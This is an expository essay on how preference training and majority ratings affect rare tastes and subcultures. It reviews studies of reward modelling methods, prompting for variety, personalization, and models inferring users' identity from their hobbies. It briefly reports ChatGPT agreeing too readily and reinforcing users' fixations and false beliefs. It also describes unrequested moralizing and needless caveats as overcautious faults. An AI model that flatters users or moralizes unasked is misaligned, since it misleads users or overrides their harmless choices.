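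This is a useful counterexample to the claim that assistants always discourage or pathologize such interests, but the evidence is weak. The benefit appears only as a label within a broader theme about organizing thoughts and tasks, with no count or quotation. The posts contain much more about making blunt messages polite and interpreting what other people mean. The researchers also couldn't verify who wrote the posts, and people with strong feelings about ChatGPT are more likely to post about it.

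Other posts in the same collection describe a loss. One user had begun running every email through ChatGPT and came to feel that "computer algorithms", rather than the user, were dealing with people. The user called this "the ultimate masking", a reference to the effort of hiding autistic traits to fit in. A person could therefore enjoy talking to ChatGPT about lichens and still let it remove all of that enthusiasm from a message to a colleague.

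Ma, Zhang and colleagues also report that ChatGPT agreed too readily and reinforced fixations and false beliefs, which is the opposite problem to discouragement. If raters reward agreement, preference training could make an assistant more encouraging about an odd hobby, even though most raters don't share it. The posts don't show whether this happens, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that majority ratings always work against minority tastes. The audit of advice to autistic users instead measured which of two options a model recommended, so an assistant could respond warmly to a user's interests and still give overcautious advice.

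### What happens to communities

A subculture can shrink even if none of its members' tastes change. Gupta and colleagues worry about what they call the solipsistic reader-writer, someone who directs a story and reads it without involving another person. Fan fiction depends on people sharing stories and commenting on them. A fan who gets exactly the *Freedom Planet* story she wants from a chatbot keeps her taste, but other fans never see the story, and she may stop reading theirs.

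They describe one case in which a chatbot disturbed such a relationship. A writer was publishing a long fan-fiction story in instalments every two weeks. In April 2025 she wrote on Reddit that a devoted reader had been feeding each chapter into ChatGPT to get a version of the next one while waiting. She said "it hurt my chest". The reader clearly still loved the story, but if many such writers gave up, the fandom would lose work that readers still wanted. The authors acknowledge that other people may share their AI stories with friends or post them on fan sites, which could bring a community new material.

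None of the studies in this section follows a subculture's membership or practices over time. The Reddit series that Sourati and colleagues analysed comes closest, since it covers a large body of hobby writing over almost seven years. But it tracks the complexity of the prose, not how many people posted, how many newcomers stayed, or whether the stories' subjects became less varied. A forum that bans AI-written work might look healthy by this measure because its prose stays varied, even while it loses members to private chatbots.

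Fan-fiction archives could provide better evidence because writers label each story with its characters, relationships and themes. Researchers could count how many people post in each fandom every month, how many first-time writers return, and what share of stories feature rare pairings. They could then compare small fandoms with large ones before and after chatbots spread, and compare communities that ban AI work with similar ones that allow it.

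If the share of rare pairings fell among writers who stayed, that would suggest their tastes were narrowing, or at least that they were writing about fewer of them. If the mix of pairings held steady while the number of writers fell, fans might be leaving for chatbots that give them what they want. In that case, chatbots would harm the subculture by serving rare tastes well enough to draw fans away, which is not the harm that critics of majority ratings have in mind.

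## Tests of methods for protecting rare preferences

Developers can try to protect rare preferences when they collect ratings, when they train a model, or when someone uses it. Researchers have tested methods at each stage, though mostly for groups much larger than a subculture, such as whole countries.

### Showing raters more varied answers

Raters can't reward an answer they never see, and developers usually draw four candidates independently, so all four may be near-copies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tests a remedy called negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely to appear beside it. The researchers asked each model for all four answers at once, with the instruction to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The instruction didn't mention traditional values or "survival" values, such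 as economic security. Averaged across models, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one answer reflecting survival values rose from 30% to 53%.

The researchers then checked whether models could learn more from these sets. They took requests from PRISM, an existing collection of ratings, and prepared three versions of the candidates:

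- answers drawn independently from one Llama model;
- the original answers, drawn independently from 21 models;
- varied sets that the same Llama model wrote under the new instruction.

GPT-4o chose the answers that best fitted a particular value, and the researchers trained two Llama models on its choices. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained model or the original fitted the value better. When the candidate answers were drawn independently, it picked the trained models little more than half the time, even when the candidates came from 21 models. It picked models fine-tuned on choices from the varied sets about 70% to 90% of the time.

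The experiment used the same judge for training and testing, but this is less of a problem because all three versions had that judge. A more important limit is that every choice in a training set favoured the same value. The experiment therefore shows that varied candidates let a model learn a preference that all its raters share. Varied candidates make a minority preference visible but don't protect it on their own, because the traditional answer would still lose if only one rater in 20 chose it and developers pooled the votes.

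The researchers collected the Community Alignment dataset by sampling candidates with an instruction about values, and the median rater made 67 comparisons. Such an instruction is more likely to produce a religious answer than to produce a stained photograph. Developers could instead ask for variety in style or subject, or have members of subcultures write some of the candidates.

### Training for the worst-off group

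Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 as an alternative to pooling everyone's ratings. The developer decides how many groups of raters to look for and creates a reward model for each. An algorithm assigns every rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits each reward model to its own raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. At each training step, the developer finds the group whose reward model gives the assistant's answers the lowest average score and adjusts the assistant to raise that score.

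In the film-review experiment, ordinary RLHF ignored the minority's wish for short texts, but MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups, and the algorithm assigned all of them to the correct group after four rounds. GPT-4 also judged how often each group would prefer the trained model's answers to the starting model's. Averaged over three datasets, the second group preferred the MaxMin answers 57% of the time. It preferred the ordinary RLHF answers only 45% of the time when the first group outnumbered it ten to one.

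That comparison probably overstates the advantage of MaxMin-RLHF, which seems to have been trained on data from two groups of equal size. When the groups were equal, ordinary RLHF scored 53%, about four points less than MaxMin-RLHF. The test used only 50 requests per dataset.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, examined what happens when the worst-off group is also small. In a version of the film-review experiment, the minority did roughly as well as the majority under MaxMin-RLHF only once it made up about 20% of raters. Smaller minorities do worse because the method trains a separate reward model for each group, using only that group's ratings. The bound on each model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so a group that supplies 1% of them has a bound about ten times as wide as the full dataset would give.

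By this reasoning, the number of ratings a group supplies matters more than its share of the total, so the 20% figure is not a general threshold. A group that supplies 1% of ten million ratings still supplies 100,000.

SharedRep-RLHF reduces the problem by letting the groups' reward models share most of what they learn. The models learn a common set of features from everyone's ratings, and each group has its own weights for those features. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two methods on film reviews and school mathematics. In the film test, both groups liked short reviews, but the minority mainly wanted positive ones. In the mathematics test, both groups cared somewhat about correct answers, but the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted detailed, Socratic explanations. The table shows how well each method satisfied the minority.

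| Minority's share of raters | Films, MaxMin | Films, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A model trained on the groups' true preferences scored 0.808 on films and 0.415 on mathematics, so both methods fell far short of fully serving the minority. Sharing helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the group then had enough ratings of its own and the shared features didn't capture everything distinctive about it.

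### Why subcultures are harder still

The minorities in these experiments were large compared with most subcultures. A panel of 100,000 would include about ten collectors of stained photographs. At 67 comparisons each, they would supply about 670, few or none of them about photographs. Sharing features would help only if other people's ratings had trained the reward model to detect relevant ones, such as light leaks.

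Subcultures also overlap, but both methods put each rater in exactly one group. A woman who loves lichens and rare pairings may agree with most people about recipes, emails and travel plans. An algorithm that sorts her by all her choices will probably place her with people who share her views on email length, because her ratings contain far more evidence about that. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid the sorting problem by assuming the developer already knows each rater's group, but no existing label identifies lichen enthusiasts. A developer who sorts raters automatically still has to guess the number of groups.

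Even with perfect labels, serving the worst-off group first has a problem. Suppose 90% of users want stories about Harry Potter himself, the other 10% belong to 1,000 tiny fandoms, and each group enjoys only its own kind of story. If the assistant can't tell who is asking, it makes the worst-off group as happy as possible by giving all 1,001 groups an equal share of the stories. Everyone, including the 90%, would then get a story they like about once in 1,000 requests. Preference matching would keep Harry's share at 90%, but each fandom's stories would appear only once in 10,000 requests. Training can do little for thousands of incompatible tastes unless the assistant learns which one the user has.

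### Cultural reward models that damp strong disagreement

Another approach trains a separate reward model for each group and lets the developer choose which to use. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, did this for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They started from a "global" reward model trained on broad data and selected each country's ratings in two steps:

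1. They dropped comparisons on which the country's rater and the global model agreed, since these reveal nothing distinctive.
2. They gave less weight to the remaining comparisons the more strongly the global model disagreed.

At the standard setting, if the global model scores a Chilean rater's choice half a point below the answer she rejected, the comparison gets a weight of 0.61. If the gap is three points, the weight is 0.05.

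The table shows how often the resulting models correctly predicted raters' choices, averaged over the seven countries. The last column covers only comparisons where the rater's choice differed from the global model's prediction, so the global model's accuracy there is zero by definition.

| Training on the country's ratings | All comparisons | Comparisons that contradict the global model |
|---|---|---|
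| All ratings, equal weight | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Dropping agreements only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Reduced weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Both steps | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Both steps, tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The tuned version was the most accurate overall, but it got more than 70% of the distinctive preferences wrong. Oh and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, because they deliberately damp extreme preferences within a minority, partly to keep cultural training from entrenching biased or harmful content. They also argue that a strong disagreement is more likely than a mild one to be a rater's mistake.

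Giving less weight to choices that contradict a global reward model is sensible when the only evidence is a single click, since the person may have pressed the wrong button. But a collector who prefers a fogged print to a clean one will contradict the model strongly, so this method would nearly erase her choice. Developers could separate rare tastes from mistakes by checking whether the same person makes the same kind of choice repeatedly, and give less weight only to disagreements that don't recur.

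The gains also depended on the reward model. With a larger reward model from Tülu 3, the best version reached 63.0%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training on the country's ratings. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that national averages can hide minorities within a country, and nearly all subcultures are such minorities.

### Rewarding variety during training

Developers can also reward variety directly, without identifying any groups. DARLING, a method from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), has the model generate several answers to each request during training. A classifier identifies which answers differ in meaning, and the method multiplies each answer's quality score by a measure of how much it differs from the others. On tests of instruction following and creative writing, the researchers reported higher quality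 and more novelty than with quality-only training.

A simplified example shows how this could help a rare taste. Suppose a model writes three stories about Harry, each with a quality score of 0.8, and one romance between minor characters with a score of 0.5. The romance differs from all three other stories, so it keeps its 0.5. Each Harry story differs from only one of the other three, so its score falls to a third of 0.8, or about 0.27. Training would therefore make the romance more common, and its advantage would shrink until the two balanced, with Harry in about 62% of the stories, ignoring the KL penalty.

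But the method can't reward a story the model never writes. Multiplying a quality score that is close to zero also leaves it close to zero, so a reward model that gives very low scores to stained photographs would still suppress them. The variety doesn't have to match anyone's taste either, since a story set on a submarine earns the bonus as easily as a rare pairing does. Running the fan-fiction coverage test before and after this kind of training would show whether the extra stories resemble what fans write.

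### Asking for variety

Users and developers can ask a model for variety without retraining it. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, on 12 topics and 15 models, with 50 answers each time. One asked for an original metaphor that avoided clichés. Another told the model to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. The most effective rewording by several measures cast the model as a poet known for startling images.

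All five made the answers more varied by most measures based on embeddings. The evidence that they produced new ideas is weaker. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas, which counts rare ideas for less than common ones, rose only from about 3.3 to 4, which could easily be chance. The share of answers the labelling model couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those answers could contain fresh ideas or confused ones, and the experiment didn't measure quality.

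Rewording is still useful because it is easy. A company could add such an instruction automatically, so users wouldn't have to know the trick. Schaeffer and colleagues use the result to challenge Jiang and colleagues' original call for changes to training. For a rare taste, though, a general request for originality has the same weakness as a general reward for variety, because it moves the model away from the river metaphor but not towards anything a particular reader loves.

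### Controls over image style

AttriCtrl gives users of image generators more specific control than a request for originality does, by letting them adjust attributes such as brightness and detail separately. Guo and colleagues object that it covers few dimensions and doesn't provide for deliberate ugliness. A collector could use it to darken a picture but not to request the chemical stains of badly stored film.

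Users need negative guidance because writing "no glasses" in an ordinary caption often fails, and can even make glasses more likely. Guo and Du propose cancelling an unwanted word's signal by adding its negative to the parts of the image that respond to the word. The correction is strongest where the unwanted thing is starting to appear.

They tested this on 200 deliberately difficult pairs of prompts, such as a bicycle without wheels. Their method scored 0.42 to 0.55 for leaving out the unwanted element, depending on the method's strength, compared with 0.32 to 0.38 for earlier methods designed for fast generators and 0.30 for the standard method on slower ones. It still often failed. A photographer could use it to avoid sharpness and uniform lighting, but removing these won't by itself create the particular flaws she wants.

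### Personalization from a user's history

An assistant that knows a user's tastes doesn't have to give everyone the same default. It could learn those tastes from a written profile, remembered conversations or records of what the user has read and watched. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines*, tried to make such records reflect the user's own taste instead of general popularity.

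One system has a language model write short descriptions of taste, called guidelines, from many users' histories. A separate model scores how well each guideline fits a particular user and item, then scores it again with the user and item blanked out, so that only the item's popularity remains. Subtracting the second score from the first shows which guidelines the user's own history supports. The language model receives the best of these before making its recommendation.

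In the test, GPT-3.5 had to find two items that a user had liked among 18 random ones. For films, its first choice was correct 24% of the time with ordinary prompting and 36% with the guidelines. The gains were smaller for music (20% to 26%) and books (27% to 31%). Removing the subtraction step lowered recall (the share of liked items found) from 0.35 to 0.25 for films, but only by about 0.01 for music and 0.02 for books.

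The results for rarer items were mixed. With a small Qwen model, the system recommended a wider range of items from the less popular half of the music and book catalogues than four rival methods did. For films, two rivals recommended a slightly wider range. In all three datasets, the two other methods built on the same language model recommended less popular items on average than the system did.

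A more basic problem for subcultures is that the system merges similar guidelines into a pool of common types. Li and colleagues say one benefit of merging is that it removes "individual user quirks", and recall on films fell to 0.19 without it. Merging makes sense for improving average accuracy, but an unusual user may want the system to remember her quirks. A written profile that she can read and edit would be safer, because she could restore what merging removed.

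### When models infer people from their hobbies

The main objection to personalization is that a model may replace a person's tastes with a stereotype. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested three small open models on 14,000 constructed conversations. In each, a user introduced themselves, with or without stating a gender, race, age group or social class. The user then spent six turns asking about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral or stereotypically linked to some group.

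The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to see what the model had inferred about the user. When the user had stated nothing about race, the probe classified Gemma's user as Asian in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian interests. For Llama, the figures were zero and 24.6%.

Stating an identity helped but didn't always prevent errors. For example, a man who asked about designing clothes could still be mistaken for a woman.

 

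Llama's probe gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations where the user's interests didn't fit stereotypes of the gender they had stated. Gemma was the most affected by such interests, and for some groups its probe matched the stereotype more often than what the user had stated.

The models rarely revealed these inferences when the user asked directly. When the user hadn't stated an identity, they named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers to questions such as "What is my race?" The inferences did appear in some indirect answers. For example, after a conversation about stereotypically Asian interests, Llama wrote a story about the user's own culture that featured Korean street food and K-pop.

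The experiment tests whether models infer a user's identity from their hobbies. It doesn't test whether models then recommend what they associate with that identity, though Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier work in which assumed identity changed recommendations. If a model does both, people with unusual combinations of interests could lose the most. A retired man who designs clothes might get suggestions meant for a young woman and have no way of knowing why.

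The researchers tried to correct the inferences by adjusting the models' internal activity. This worked well when the user had stated an identity and the adjustment pushed the model towards it. When the user had stated nothing, pushing the model towards "no information" generally failed, and indirect answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. These results favour basing personalization on stated tastes. With a profile that reads "I like expired film and want the stains left in", the model can follow the user's taste without inferring their identity.

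### What developers tell their models

Developers already reject, in their written principles, much of the behaviour that critics fear. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues ask the model to help people on their own terms and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. They list unrequested moralizing and needless caveats as faults of an overcautious assistant. When a legal activity endangers only the user, they want Claude to weigh the user's welfare but generally favour autonomy. This covers climbing without ropes, and the case for autonomy is stronger for a harmless hobby such as collecting lichens.

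OpenAI's Model Spec treats autonomy similarly. It directs models to assume good intentions, support intellectual freedom and avoid steering users towards the model's own agenda. OpenAI applies these rules when it objects to moralizing about a tobacco business plan. Neither company sets a measurable standard for how varied an assistant's default suggestions should be.

A written principle also has to change the model's behaviour, and a change trained in one kind of conversation may not carry over to others. A model that learned not to moralize about politics or religion might still moralize about an open relationship. The principles are good evidence of what the companies intend, but only an audit across many harmless tastes could show whether the models follow them.

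### What an assistant owes someone with a rare taste

The least disputed duty is to follow an explicit, harmless request. Guo and colleagues argue that image generators are creative tools and so extend the user's agency. A tool that beautifies a picture the user wanted to be ugly overrides her decision, and if no setting can turn this off, she has no way to refuse it. Some failures are excusable because a model may misread a request or be unable to fulfil it, but that doesn't justify training a model to ignore requests it has understood.

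Withholding unsolicited judgement is a slightly weaker duty because it has exceptions. If a user asks for a lens to examine lichens, the assistant has no need to comment on her social life. But if she mentions that she hasn't slept for three days, it can reasonably ask about her health. As with distress detection, it is hard to decide how much evidence should prompt such a question.

People disagree most about whether an assistant should also offer rare options that nobody has asked for. Guo and colleagues accept general preferences as a reasonable default but warn of value capture, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for what happens when a simple measure, such as a step count, replaces the richer value it stood for. If an aesthetic score decides what millions of people see first, they may come to judge pictures by the qualities the score rewards. An assistant that only followed explicit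 requests wouldn't prevent this, because people who had absorbed the standard would stop asking for anything else.

### The case for majority defaults

A default is for a user the assistant knows almost nothing about. The best guess is the answer that most people want, and any departure from it makes the typical user worse off. If 999 people in 1,000 want a sharp holiday photograph, an assistant that sometimes returns a fogged one will disappoint them far more often than it pleases the one person who wants it fogged.

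The people who have to ask are also the ones best able to do so. Devotees generally know what they want and can describe it, while beginners often can't. The WildChat users who requested fiction, for example, opened with about 100 words of instructions. Someone who has just bought a first camera needs a dependable starting point and may not recognize a strange suggestion.

Somebody would also have to choose which rare options to offer. There are thousands of harmless minority tastes, and a developer who promoted a few would be replacing the majority's taste with their own. The LAION predictor illustrates this risk, because it gave a small circle of AI enthusiasts great influence over training pictures. A poor imitation could also misrepresent a subculture to newcomers. Even when a model's fan fiction came close to a human passage in meaning, it clearly matched the style less than half the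 time.

These arguments are weaker when the user wants a list than when they want a single answer. If someone asks for ten photography projects and the tenth is expired film instead of another conventional idea, an uninterested reader loses a few seconds. Someone who would love expired film but has never heard of it could discover it this way, and the advice to "just ask" can't help them. Choosing the unusual idea at random from many tastes would reduce the developer's power to pick favourites.

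A company could test whether unusual suggestions do any good by randomly assigning some users to receive one unusual idea in each list of ten. It could then record how many people try the idea, return to it a month later, or ask to stop receiving such ideas. If almost nobody returned to the unusual ideas, the case for leaving them out by default would be much stronger.
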